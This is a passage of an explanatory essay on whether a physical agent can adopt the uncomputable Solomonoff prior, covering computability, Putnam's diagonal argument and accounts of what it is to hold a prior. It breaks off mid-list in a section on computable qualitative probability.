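# Can an agent adopt an uncomputable prior? Limits on Bayesian reasoning by physical agents

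## Priors, computability and the question of adoption

In Bayesian theories of reasoning, a prior is the probability distribution that an agent holds before it sees some piece of evidence and then revises in light of that evidence. Much of what the agent ends up believing depends on its prior, so people have long looked for one general enough to use for any subject. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence, published what is still the most general candidate. His prior is uncomputable, meaning that no computer program can work out its values, however much time and memory the program has. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a person or an AI system could nonetheless adopt such a prior.

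### Priors and updating

Bayesians call a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1, a credence. Most accept two rules. First, credences in a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, must add up to 1. Second, when evidence arrives, the agent must change its credences by conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this as zeroing and rescaling. The agent sets its credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes to 0, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again.

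Someone about to watch a coin toss considers two hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that it has heads on both sides. Her prior gives 0.8 to the fair coin and 0.2 to the two-headed one. Before the first toss she therefore has credence 0.4 in a fair coin landing heads, 0.4 in a fair coin landing tails, and 0.2 in a two-headed coin landing heads. When the coin lands heads, her credence in a fair coin landing tails drops to zero. The other two credences add up to 0.6, and dividing each by 0.6 gives 2/3 for the fair coin and 1/3 for the two-headed one. After a second head, her credence in each hypothesis is 1/2.

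Someone who began with a credence of 0.99 that the coin was fair would still be at about 0.96 after the same two heads. If they began with 1, their credence would never change, because the alternative would start at zero and rescaling zero always gives zero.

The two rules don't determine which of these people started with the right prior, and the same gap appears in serious cases. Suppose an ornithologist has seen a hundred ravens, all black. If her prior treated the colour of each raven as a separate toss of a fair coin, she will still give probability 1/2 to the next one being black, without breaking either rule. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians accept every coherent prior. Objective Bayesians want further constraints, such as spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to, and they have long argued about how to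 state these constraints.

### What a machine can compute

Solomonoff's answer to the problem draws on the theory of computation, which goes back to Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). Turing compared a person doing a calculation to a machine with a finite number of internal states and a paper tape divided into squares. The machine scans one square at a time. Its state and the symbol on that square determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Turing's first example has four states and prints 010101... forever.

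A Turing machine has unlimited tape and time. De Mol (2018) points out in *Turing Machines* that some functions count as computable even though computing them would take more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Proofs that no Turing machine can compute a function are therefore strong results, because they don't depend on limits on memory or time. Most computer scientists also accept the Church–Turing thesis that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation a person could do by following a definite procedure.

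Turing showed how to build a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and computes whatever that machine would compute. An ordinary computer does much the same when it runs any program loaded onto it, up to the limits of its memory.

Even a universal machine cannot solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could do it. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible, so H cannot exist. If a program does stop, running it for long enough will show this. But a program that has run for a year may stop tomorrow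 or never, and no general method can determine which.

The same ideas apply to numbers. A real number is computable if some program can approximate it to any desired precision. The standard example is π, whose digits never end but can be computed by a short program to any desired length. An uncomputable number can be defined using a list of all programs in some fixed order. It lies between 0 and 1, and its nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it does not. Every digit has a definite value, but no program can compute them all, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

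Suppose an agent's data arrive as a string of 0s and 1s, which can encode observations such as raven colours or weather records. A prior P gives each finite string x a probability P(x) that the data will begin with x. After seeing x, the agent predicts a 1 with probability P(x1)/P(x), as conditionalization requires. Sven Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) uses the standard definition, on which P is computable if a single program, given any string x and any positive whole number k, returns a fraction that differs from P(x) by less than 1/k. A prior can therefore be computable even if its values have infinitely many digits, as when each bit is independently 1 with probability 1/π. A prior is uncomputable when no single program can approximate all its values to within any chosen margin of error.

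### The Solomonoff prior

Solomonoff's idea was to let a universal machine define the probabilities. The machine he needs reads its program one bit at a time and cannot erase what it has already printed. The Solomonoff prior M gives a string x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over the minimal programs p that make the machine print something beginning with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. A program is minimal here if no shorter initial piece of it would already have produced x. Without that condition, every useless extension of a working program would count again.

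M(x) is the probability that a machine prints something starting with x if the bits of its program are chosen by tossing a fair coin, since a particular program of length |p| then comes up with probability 2^(−|p|). Strings with short programs get high probability. Suppose that on some universal machine a 20-bit program prints zeros forever. Then a thousand zeros in a row have a probability of at least 2^(−20), about one in a million, whereas a prior that treats each bit as a fair toss gives them 2^(−1000). Most thousand-bit strings have no pattern that a program could use to shorten them, so the shortest program for each is roughly one that contains the string itself.

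Some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything more, so M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x). This makes M a semimeasure, which is like a probability distribution except for this shortfall, though there are ways to rescale it into a proper distribution. M also depends on the choice of universal machine. Any two versions agree up to a constant factor, which can be large.

What attracts people to M is a property called dominance. One prior dominates another if it gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the other's probability, and M dominates every computable prior. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, give the constant. For any computable prior P there is a machine that turns random bits into strings with P's probabilities. The universal machine can imitate it after reading some introductory code q. Programs that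 start with q therefore contribute 2^(−|q|) · P(x) to M(x) by themselves, so

M(x) ≥ 2^(−|q|) · P(x) for every string x.

If q is 100 bits long, the fraction is tiny, but it does not shrink as the data grow. Statisticians often score a forecaster by adding up the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what happened. On that score, in base 2, M can never do more than 100 points worse than P, however much data there is.

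Dominance also explains why M learns computable patterns. Suppose a 300-bit program prints the entire sequence the agent observes. Then M gives every initial stretch of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−300). Each time M gives the next bit a probability of one half or less, the probability of the stretch so far is at least halved. This can happen at most 300 times, because otherwise the probability would fall below 2^(−300). From some point on, M therefore gives the correct bit a probability above one half every time, and that probability converges to 1. If the data come from a random source, such as a coin with a computable bias, M's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Neth calls M a "universal pattern detector" because of such results.

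The bound on M's score holds even if the world is uncomputable. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defended M on this ground in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009), an online discussion that the computer engineer Wei Dai started. He argued that if a person's reasoning is computable, M already includes it, even when the person is reasoning about uncomputable things. No computable forecasting method can therefore beat M by more than a fixed amount.

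Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) go much further in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. They compare the role of M in inductive reasoning to that of set theory in mathematics, and suggest that M arguably solves the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference. Sterkenburg (2026) is sceptical. In *Solomonoff Induction*, he argues that the guarantees come from dominance, and that the preference for short programs, which many readers find most appealing, plays no provable part in them. He seems to be right on this point, since the argument about the 300-bit program needed only a lower bound on the probabilities, which any prior that dominates all the computable ones would supply. Replacing M with another such prior would not help, however, because they are all uncomputable.

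### Could anyone adopt it?

When critics object that nobody can calculate M, its advocates usually reply that programs can approximate it, for instance by searching for short programs under a time limit, and that the exact prior can serve as an ideal for real predictors to approach. In his paper, Neth mainly argues against combining this reply with the claim that the choice of universal machine stops mattering as data accumulate. His reason is that computable approximations need not come to agree. Near the end, he considers an objection from an anonymous referee.

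The objector claims to have adopted the Solomonoff prior itself. He uses computable approximations only as tools for calculating and reporting his probabilities, much as a person who writes 3.14159 in a calculation still means π. If two approximations disagree forever, that is a defect in the tools and does not change his beliefs.

Neth grants that this would get around his argument if anyone could do it, but he doubts that anyone can. An agent's prior must depend on something about the agent, and it seems plausible to him that a physically implemented agent can "only represent and act according to a computable prior". If the objector is right, M's guarantees hold for his real beliefs, however badly he reports them, but if Neth is right, the objector's real prior is some computable stand-in, and there are computable patterns that he will never learn.

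Neth gives the argument in a few sentences. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. An agent has adopted a prior only if it represents that prior and acts according to it.
2. A physically implemented agent can represent and act according to a prior only if the prior is computable.
3. The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable.
4. Therefore no physically implemented agent can adopt the Solomonoff prior.
5. People and AI systems are physically implemented agents, so none of them can adopt it.

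The reasoning is valid, and the uncomputability of M is a theorem. Neth does not state the link between adopting a prior and representing it, and says that what determines which prior an agent has is a difficult question he cannot fully discuss. The argument depends most on the claim about physical agents, which he offers as plausible without trying to prove it. He accordingly concludes only that it is "unclear" whether anyone can adopt an uncomputable prior.

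Sterkenburg's key premise has some merit. He asks what using M would look like in practice. An agent that has to issue a forecast cannot improve its approximation forever, so at some point it must stop and use the number it has. If a program could decide when to stop, then the forecasts as a whole come from a program, and they lack M's guarantees. If no program could decide this, then the agent is already doing something uncomputable, and the existence of computable approximations does not explain how.

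Still, the answer depends on what "adopt" and "physical" mean. The formula for M fits on one line, so in one sense a person can represent M completely. She can also act on it in some cases without calculating it. If she knows the 20-bit program for zeros, she knows that M gives a thousand zeros a probability of at least 1 in 1,048,576, so she can accept a bet on them at two million to one without knowing the exact value. Dai argued more generally in the 2009 discussion that a computable reasoner may be able to prove that one option has higher expected value than another under an uncomputable distribution, even if it can compute neither value. He conceded that it would also face choices where no proof was available either way, and that he had no theory of what it should do then. An agent could follow M where it can prove something and improvise elsewhere. Whether M is then its prior depends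 on how much of its behaviour the prior has to account for.

De Mol infers that no computer anyone could build will compute an uncomputable function, provided that physical computers are finite realizations of Turing machines. Dai wondered what would follow if a person could extend his own thinking with an uncomputable physical process. If nature allows such a process and a physical agent could use it, the agent might calculate M's values outright, and Neth's premise would be false.

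## How far the Solomonoff prior is from computable

The proof that M is uncomputable uses an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper. Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define how strongly any body of evidence supports any prediction. As Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Putnam set two conditions for such a definition. It should eventually favour any computable pattern that the data follow, because scientists would eventually notice such a pattern. A person or machine should also be able to calculate it. Putnam proved that no definition can meet both conditions.

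### Putnam's diagonal argument

In the form Neth uses, the result is that every computable prior gives probability zero to some infinite computable sequence. The probability of an infinite sequence is the limit of the probability of its first n bits as n grows.

Every computable prior P gives probability zero to some computable sequence. If P gives probability zero to some finite string, then that string followed by endless zeros is such a sequence. Otherwise, a program can build one bit by bit. At each step, it calculates the probability P gives to the next bit being 1, given the bits so far, then prints 0 if that probability is at least 1/2 and 1 if it is less. P therefore never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so the probability of the first n bits is at most 2^(−n), which shrinks to zero as n grows. This sequence is called P's diagonal sequence.

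This proof has a small gap. A program for P returns approximations, and if the true probability is exactly 1/2, no approximation may ever show whether it is above or below 1/2. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) closes the gap by letting the program act on an approximate value. If the approximation is accurate to within 0.1, the next bit can have a probability as high as 0.6, but 0.6^n also shrinks to zero, so the conclusion still holds.

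Laplace's rule of succession, for example, gives probability (k+1)/(n+2) that the next bit is 1 when k of the first n bits were 1s. It is the prior of someone who thinks the data come from a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely. Before any data, the probability of a 1 is 1/2, so the diagonal sequence starts with 0. The probability is then 1/3, so the next bit is 1. After that it is 2/4, so the next bit is 0, and then 2/5, so the next bit is 1. The sequence keeps alternating between 0 and 1 forever.

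The rule gives the first ten of these bits the probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, 1/2, 4/9, 1/2 and 5/11. Their product is 1/2772. Treating every bit as a fair coin toss would give the same ten bits a higher probability, 1/1024, so Laplace's rule does worse than chance on one of the simplest patterns. This is because the rule counts 0s and 1s but ignores their order, so all 252 arrangements of five 0s and five 1s get the same probability. After a million alternating bits, the rule still gives the next bit a probability of 1/2 of being 1.

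A statistician can add the missing pattern to her prior, but any computable prior she ends up with will have a diagonal sequence of its own. Suppose she gives 99% of her credence to Laplace's rule and 1% to the hypothesis that the data will alternate forever, starting with 0. Her new prior is still computable, and after ten bits that fit this hypothesis she will be about 97% confident in it. The new prior's diagonal sequence is 10 followed by 010101..., the same alternation with two extra bits in front. The extra bits rule out the hypothesis she added, which leaves her with Laplace's rule again.

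Carnap was not much troubled by this. Putnam's example was the hypothesis that the objects at prime-numbered positions in a series are red, and Carnap answered that no physicist would take such a law seriously. He wanted to learn only laws that make each item depend on a fixed number of the items just before it. Laplace's rule fails even at this narrower aim, because it cannot learn an alternating sequence, in which each bit depends only on the one before. But a computable prior can achieve it by spreading its probability over all laws of this kind, since a program can list them by how many preceding items they use. Whether Putnam's result is a serious problem therefore depends on whether an ideal reasoner must be able to learn every computable pattern. Solomonoff's followers think it must, so they cannot avoid the problem.

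Putnam thought scientists avoid the diagonal construction by using a method without probabilities. They accept the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far, and if anyone ever proposes the true one, they eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg answers that this method depends on a supply of hypotheses from outside. No program can list all the computable sequences without also listing programs that get stuck, so a computable supply must leave some sequences out. If scientists may have an uncomputable supply, Bayesians should be allowed one too. The diagonal construction works against any computable way of making forecasts, whether or not it uses a prior.

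### Applying the argument to M

Laplace's rule can give its diagonal sequence probability zero without contradiction because it isn't guaranteed to learn computable sequences. M is guaranteed to learn them, and Leike and Hutter (2015) use that guarantee in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* to prove that M is uncomputable.

Suppose a program could compute M. A second program could then use it to print M's diagonal sequence, and M would give the first t bits of that sequence a probability of at most 2^(−t). If the second program is L bits long, M gives everything that program prints a probability of at least 2^(−L). The first L+1 bits would therefore need a probability of at most 2^(−L−1) and at least 2^(−L), which is impossible.

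At each step, the proof uses only which of the two possible next bits has the higher probability under M. So no program can always output the more probable bit, let alone compute M's probabilities, even if either bit counts as correct when the two are equally likely.

A computable predictor can do far worse than M. Suppose a program G takes any string and guesses the next bit. G is wrong about every bit of the sequence that always does the opposite of what G guesses. If G is 1,000 bits long and the instructions for running it and flipping its guesses take another 100, then a program of 1,100 bits prints this sequence. M can therefore give the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 1,100 times, however long the sequence goes on, and its best guess is right every other time.

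These guesses are a large part of M's appeal. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes a result about data from a computable random source in which one outcome is always more likely than the others by some fixed margin. On such data, someone who follows M's best guesses will make only finitely many more mistakes than someone who knows the source. G has no such guarantee, because it makes infinitely many mistakes on its own diagonal sequence, where someone who knew the source would make none.

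### What programs can still do with M

Uncomputability comes in degrees. If a quantity is computable, a user can choose a margin of error and wait for a program to stop with an answer inside it. There are two weaker grades that matter for M:

- A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that only rise and get as close to the true value as one likes. A user can stop at any time and know that the true value is at least as high as the latest estimate, but she does not know how much higher.
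- A quantity is limit computable if a program's estimates converge on it but may move in either direction on the way. A user can still stop whenever she likes and have a number. She does not know how far off it is, or even whether it is too high or too low.

Leike and Hutter worked out where four versions of the Solomonoff prior fall.

| Version | Probability of a string | Probability of the next bit |
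|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable | Limit computable |
| M, normalised | Limit computable | Limit computable |
| M without programs whose output is finite | Not limit computable on some universal machines | Not limit computable on some universal machines |
| The same, normalised | Not limit computable on some universal machines | Not limit computable on some universal machines |

To estimate M(x) from below, a computer runs all programs side by side, giving each a little more time in every round. Whenever a minimal program p has printed something that starts with x, the computer adds 2^(−|p|) to its total. If the total reaches 0.3, the user knows that M(x) is at least 0.3 and can accept any bet on x that is favourable at that probability. But some short program may run for a billion years before it prints x, and then raise the total a lot.

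The user can also get some upper bounds, because the probabilities of all strings of a given length never add up to more than 1. If they added up to exactly 1, as they do for a true probability distribution, her upper bound on x would fall to its true probability as her estimates for the other strings rose, and she would know her margin of error. A lower semicomputable probability distribution is therefore computable, as Hutter points out. M is lower semicomputable without being computable only because it is a semimeasure, whose probabilities add up to less than 1 by an amount that no program can compute.

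Neth notes that Bayesians have good reasons to want credences that add up to 1, since someone whose credences do not can be led into a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Solomonoff's normalisation repairs M by rescaling the probabilities of 0 and 1 at each step so that they add up to 1. It keeps the ratio between them, so the best guesses stay the same, and it preserves dominance. But a true probability distribution that is lower semicomputable is also computable, and the diagonal argument rules that out for normalised M. Normalised M is only limit computable, so anyone who insists on coherent credences loses the guaranteed lower bounds.

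Predictions have the same problem even without normalisation. The probability that a 1 comes after x is M(x1)/M(x), and a program can only approach both numbers from below. The estimated fraction tends to rise when the numerator's estimate rises, and falls when only the denominator's does. Suppose a computer has so far found an 8-bit program that prints x1, with weight 4/1024, and a 9-bit program that prints x0, with weight 2/1024. The estimated probability of a 1 is then 4/6, or 2/3. Later it finds another 8-bit program that prints x0, and the estimate falls to 4/10. Then a 7-bit program that has been running all along finally prints x1. Its weight of 8/1024 raises the estimate to 12/18, or 2/3. The best guess has changed from 1 to 0 and back to 1, and the user cannot tell whether it will change again.

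Sterkenburg shows, with a proof close to Putnam's original one, that no method can even produce rising lower bounds that converge to M's predictions. If such a method existed, one could start with a string of 1s and keep extending it until the lower bound on the probability of another 1 passed 1/2. This would happen eventually, because an endless string of 1s is computable and M learns it. One could then add a 0, go back to adding 1s until the lower bound passed 1/2 again, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence would be computable and contain infinitely many 0s, each of which had a probability below 1/2 when it appeared. This is a contradiction, because on a computable sequence M can give the correct bit a probability that low only finitely many times.

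The same reasoning shows that no single program can calculate, for every string of past data, how many further 1s would be enough for M to favour another 1. M's predictions will eventually fit any computable pattern, but no general method can calculate a point by which they will.

These results weaken the comparison with π made by the objector in Neth's paper. Someone who writes 3.14159 for π knows that she is off by less than 0.00001, and she can calculate more digits if she needs them. The objector may intend his number to represent M's prediction, but even after running an approximation for a year, he cannot tell in general how close the number is.

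The last two versions in the table leave out every program that prints only finitely many bits. Such a program amounts to the hypothesis that the data end after those bits, and an agent may be sure that its data will not end. But finding out which programs to leave out is harder than the halting problem. Running a program can show that it halts, but never that it will print forever, and a program that has been silent for a while may still print another bit. For example, a program might search for pairs of primes that differ by 2 and print a 0 whenever it finds a larger pair than before. It prints forever if and only if there are infinitely many such pairs, and running it can't settle whether there are.

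Leike and Hutter turn this difficulty into a proof by designing a universal machine. On this machine, for each number n, a code of n+2 bits starts a special program. The program prints n+1 ones and a zero, then runs an endless list of searches, printing another 0 each time one succeeds. All the other programs come in pairs whose outputs are the same except that every 0 and 1 is swapped, so only the special program can make the string of n+1 ones and a zero more probable than the string of n+1 zeros and a one. The two probabilities differ by 2^(−n−2) if the special program prints forever, and are equal if one of its searches never ends. Estimates that converged on both probabilities would therefore also converge on the answer to whether the special program prints forever. Leike and Hutter choose the searches so that no program can produce such estimates for every n. They prove this only for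 specially built machines, so these versions may be easier to approximate on some other universal machine.

Leike and Hutter argue that a theoretical ideal is useless if ordinary machines cannot approximate it, so they require any ideal to be at least limit computable. M passes this test, though in a precise sense only narrowly. Hutter proves that a function is limit computable exactly when a machine with a halting oracle could compute it to any precision. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any given program ever stops. With one such oracle, a machine could calculate M's predictions as routinely as an ordinary computer calculates π. One oracle would not be enough for the versions without finite-output programs on the specially built machines.

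M could perhaps be defended by counting limit-computable predictors as legitimate methods, but Sterkenburg argues that this defence fails. Its appeal is that M is a lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others, whereas no computable prior dominates all other computable priors. The diagonal construction does not work against M within this class, because it needs to know at each step which bit is more likely, and rising estimates may never settle the question. Sterkenburg's objection is that a method of prediction has to be judged by its predictions, and M's predictions are only limit computable. No limit-computable predictor is best, because for any one of them a machine with a halting oracle can build a diagonal sequence, which another limit-computable predictor will get right. The same problem arises with stronger oracles. If the aim is a method that is as good as every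 method of its own kind, Sterkenburg's objection seems decisive. Someone who only wants to learn every computable pattern can still use M as a standard, but must accept that it is not a method in the ordinary sense.

### Computable priors and computable hypotheses

Whether a prior is computable is a different question from whether its hypotheses are computable. For example, an agent can have a computable prior and be certain that its data are uncomputable.

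The fair-coin prior, for example, is easy to compute, since it gives every string of n bits the probability 2^(−n). Yet it gives probability 1 to the data being uncomputable, meaning that no program can print the whole infinite sequence. Each particular infinite sequence has probability zero, because 2^(−n) shrinks to zero as n grows. There are infinitely many programs, but they can be put in a list, and so can the sequences they print. The probability that the data is one of the listed sequences is the sum of their probabilities, which is zero. Hutter describes a stronger result, that with probability 1 the sequence is also incompressible, so that no program much shorter than n bits can print its first n bits.

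A prior can be uncomputable even if all its hypotheses are simple. Let h be the uncomputable number whose binary digits record which programs halt. Suppose a prior gives probability h to an endless string of 0s and 1−h to an endless string of 1s. A short program can print either string. But the probability that the first bit is 0 is h, which no program can approximate to any desired precision, so the weights make the prior uncomputable.

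M is more like this second prior. It consists entirely of programs, and a computer can run any one of them. But no computer can, in general, calculate the total probability they give to a string, because it cannot determine which of the programs that have not yet printed the string eventually will.

M also does not assume that the data are computable. The programs in its definition receive random bits, and some of them copy those bits to the output. M therefore dominates the fair-coin prior, and since the fair-coin prior gives all its probability to uncomputable sequences, M gives the set of them positive probability too. The fair-coin prior is easy to compute, so an agent could use it while being convinced that the world is uncomputable. An agent that was sure some program generates everything it sees, but had no idea which, would need an uncomputable prior to avoid ruling any out.

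## What makes it true that an agent has a particular prior

Neth's doubt about uncomputable priors depends on what it takes to have a prior, and he leaves that question open. Rescorla notes in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* that Bayesians usually treat credence as primitive and don't explain what it is to have one. Leaving this unexplained does no harm when a statistician writes a prior into her code, but it matters for M, because a computable agent can adopt M on some accounts of what having a prior involves and not on others.

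Icard, in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, suggests a modest test: an agent's probabilities should reflect how likely things look to the agent, respond to evidence, and combine with what the agent wants to guide its actions.

### Defining a prior and endorsing it

The easiest way to adopt a prior is to write down its definition and declare it one's own. The objector in Neth's paper starts this way, and a computable agent can do it for M, whose definition takes one line.

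Endorsing a description of a prior is too easy to count as adopting that prior. For example, the description "the prior that gives probability 1 to whatever data the agent will in fact observe" picks out exactly one prior, and that prior's predictions are perfect. Anyone can endorse this description, but endorsing it tells them nothing about tomorrow's weather.

Endorsing a prior also need not affect what anyone does. Suppose a forecaster declares that M is her prior, and then always predicts the average rainfall of the past ten years. A colleague who wants to know what she will predict next can ignore the declaration. She doesn't update her declared prior on evidence or use it to guide her actions, so it fails Icard's test. Endorsing M could still matter if it committed her to changing her forecasts in certain circumstances, but then the difference would come from the commitment.

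### Computing its values

A much stricter view is that an agent has a prior only if it can compute the probability of any string to any precision. On this view, no computable agent has M, because M is uncomputable.

The view fits many computer programs well. A spam filter that calculates the probability of each message has its prior in this sense. But the view fits people badly, even when the prior is computable. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who described agents guided by complete probability and value functions but thought it very unlikely that a real person could store and process so much information.

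Icard illustrates the problem with beliefs about furniture. If a room may or may not contain each of five items, there are 32 possible rooms and, by his count, 80 conditional probabilities, such as the probability of a stove given a sink. With 40 items, there are over a trillion possible rooms. People easily answer questions about these probabilities, at least roughly, but they can't have a stored number for each one, and few could calculate an answer to three decimal places. If having a prior required storing or calculating such numbers, people would have almost no priors, and M would not be a special case.

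### Drawing samples from it

Icard proposes that the brain holds a model that generates possible situations at random, and that a person's probability for an event is the proportion of the time her model would generate it. She may be unable to state or even calculate this number, but it is a fact about how her model works.

He shows how this could work with a small neural network for the five items of furniture. Each item has a unit that can be on or off, and a weight connects each pair of units. The weight between stove and sink is positive, and the weight between stove and chair is negative. The units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on which other units are on, and after a while the pattern of active units counts as a sample room. The probability that a sample contains a chair is 0.81 if the window and lamp units are held on, and 0.24 if the stove and sink units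 are held on instead. Ten weights are enough to determine all 80 conditional probabilities.

An agent can make a decision by drawing a few samples, adding up how well each option would turn out across them, and choosing the option with the highest total. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) uses a related idea to explain systematic biases in people's probability judgments, since estimates based on samples can differ from the underlying probabilities.

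M looks ideal for this account. If a computer feeds fair coin tosses to a universal machine, the probability that the output begins with x is M(x), by definition. A computable agent with a source of random bits can therefore draw exact samples from M, even though M is uncomputable. This seems to contradict Neth's claim.

But this works only because the universal machine may stop printing forever. If a sampler prints infinitely many bits with probability 1, a program can compute its output probabilities. To find the probability that the output begins with a string x of n bits, the program simulates the sampler for k steps on every possible sequence of k coin tosses. Each sequence has probability 2^(−k). On some sequences the sampler prints x, on others it prints a different n-bit string, and on the rest it has not yet printed n bits. As k grows, the total probability of these unfinished sequences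 shrinks to zero, because the sampler eventually prints n bits with probability 1. The program increases k until that total is smaller than the allowed error. The true probability of x then lies between the share of sequences on which the sampler has printed x and that share plus the share of unfinished sequences.

Suppose, for example, a sampler chooses its first bit by tossing two coins. It prints 1 if both land heads, prints 0 if exactly one does, and tosses both again if neither does. The probability that it prints 1 within five rounds is 341/1024, and the probability that it is still tossing after five rounds is 1/1024. The total probability of a 1 is therefore between 341/1024 and 342/1024, and its exact value is 1/3.

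With a universal machine, the unfinished share may never shrink to zero, and no program can compute how much of it will stay unfinished. Icard (2017) proves in *Beyond Almost-Sure Termination* that programs that can toss coins and may run forever without answering can sample from exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures. His proof covers programs that print a single finite string and stop, and it shows how to build a sampler from rising estimates of each string's probability. Whenever the estimate for a string rises, say from 0.30 to 0.32, the sampler reserves a new stretch of length 0.02 for that string on the line from 0 to 1. It also tosses coins to generate the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1. Once it has enough digits to place the number inside a reserved stretch, it prints the string for that stretch. If the number lies outside every reserved stretch, it never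 prints anything.

Icard doesn't think cognitive scientists should mind if a program sometimes never returns an answer. His example is a program that predicts when a hare will catch a tortoise. The tortoise starts a few steps ahead and moves one step at a time, while the hare makes random leaps that average one step per turn. The hare catches the tortoise with probability 1, and about three quarters of simulated races end within 100 steps, but about one in ten thousand was still going after ten million. If the tortoise were very slightly faster, some races would never end, and it would be hard to tell the difference from simulations. There is also no general way to check, because *Analyzing Expected Outcomes and Almost–Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs is Hard* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2014) proves that deciding whether a probabilistic program stops with probability 1 is harder than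 the halting problem.

A real brain or computer will cut off a simulation that takes too long, so the whole system always stops. Icard accepts this, but he thinks the unlimited program can still be the right description of what the system does, just as programmers describe software without mentioning the memory limits of a particular laptop. On that view, an agent that ran a universal machine on coin tosses and stopped after an hour could perhaps count as sampling from M, because the time limit would be a detail of its construction.

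A more serious problem arises when the agent receives data. After seeing x, it needs to sample the next bit with the probability M gives it after x. It could run the universal machine on fresh coin tosses until some output begins with x, and then read the next bit. But a run may print the first half of x and then stall, and the agent can't tell whether to keep waiting or start again. If it starts many runs at once and uses the first to print x and another bit, it will favour fast programs, which M does not.

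No method can sample from M's predictions after conditioning on data. If one could, simulating it on all possible coin tosses would give rising lower bounds that converge to those predictions, and Sterkenburg proved that no method can produce such bounds. Icard concludes that no probabilistic program can represent M once it has been conditioned on data, and he calls this disappointing because the point of M is to learn. An agent can sample from M before it has seen any data, but it cannot then sample from the beliefs it should have after conditioning. By Icard's own test, M would not be the agent's prior in any useful sense, because the agent's probabilities would not respond to evidence.

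### Comparisons and choices

Frank Ramsey, one of the founders of the subjective theory of probability, held that a degree of belief is roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it" (quoted in Icard). The statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities from preferences. If someone would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if a coin lands heads, she thinks rain is more likely than heads. Lewis proposed that an agent's probabilities are the ones an interpreter would assign to make the best sense of its behaviour as a whole.

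These accounts rely on representation theorems. Suppose someone can compare any two events, judging one more likely or both equally likely, and her comparisons are transitive. Suppose they also respect addition, so that if she thinks a red ball at least as likely as a blue one, she thinks "red or green" at least as likely as "blue or green". If her comparisons meet some further conditions, exactly one probability function agrees with all of them, and that function is her prior. Konek counts Savage, Bruno de Finetti and I. J. Good among the many Bayesians who give such comparisons a central role in explaining credence. Elliott, in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, prefers to start from choices, because he thinks comparisons alone usually don't give numerical probabilities all the meaning that Bayesian theories need.

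None of this requires anyone to calculate a probability. Lopez-Wild quotes Savage and the economist Milton Friedman, who held that people behave "as if" they calculated expected utilities and that it doesn't matter whether they really do. On this view, perhaps an agent could have M as its prior by betting in accordance with M without calculating it, just as a good billiard player finds the right angle without doing any geometry.

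It could not do so in general, because one could work out M's values from the bets. Suppose a person can compare any event with the results of tossing a fair coin. To find her probability for rain tomorrow, one can first ask whether she thinks rain is more likely than heads. If she does, her probability is above 1/2, and the next comparison is with an event of probability 3/4, such as getting at least one head in two tosses. If she thinks rain is less likely than that, the next comparison is with an event of probability 5/8. If she thinks rain is more likely than that, the next is with an event of probability 11/16. If she again thinks rain is more likely, four answers have placed her probability between 11/16 and 3/4, an interval of length 1/16. Each answer halves the interval, so n answers fix her probability to within 2^(−n).

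Now suppose a program produces all her answers. A second program can supply the questions, and together they compute her probability for any event to any precision, so her prior is computable. Unless physics allows it to compute more than a Turing machine can, an agent that answers every such question either has a computable prior or gives answers that fit no prior. This is true whether the agent consults a formula, follows its instincts or has never heard of M.

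If her probability for rain is exactly 3/4, a program that works by ever closer approximation may never finish comparing rain with an event of probability 3/4. The questioner can avoid this by asking two questions at once, such as whether rain is more likely than an event of probability 3/8 and whether it is less likely than one of probability 5/8. At least one answer must be yes, and a yes to either removes three eighths of the interval. The procedure then takes about one and a half times as many rounds as with single questions.

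Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Qualitative Probability*, proves a more general result that doesn't need a separate coin. He makes three main assumptions:

- The comparisons obey the usual axioms, including a continuity condition that lets probabilities add up correctly over infinitely many events.
- A program can combine simple events using "and", "or" and "not". For each simple event, a program can also list all the simple events that are strictly less likely and all those that are strictly more likely. It doesn't have to recognise ties.
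- Every event with positive probability contains smaller events that also have positive probability, so that it can always be divided further. Mathematicians call such a probability atomless.

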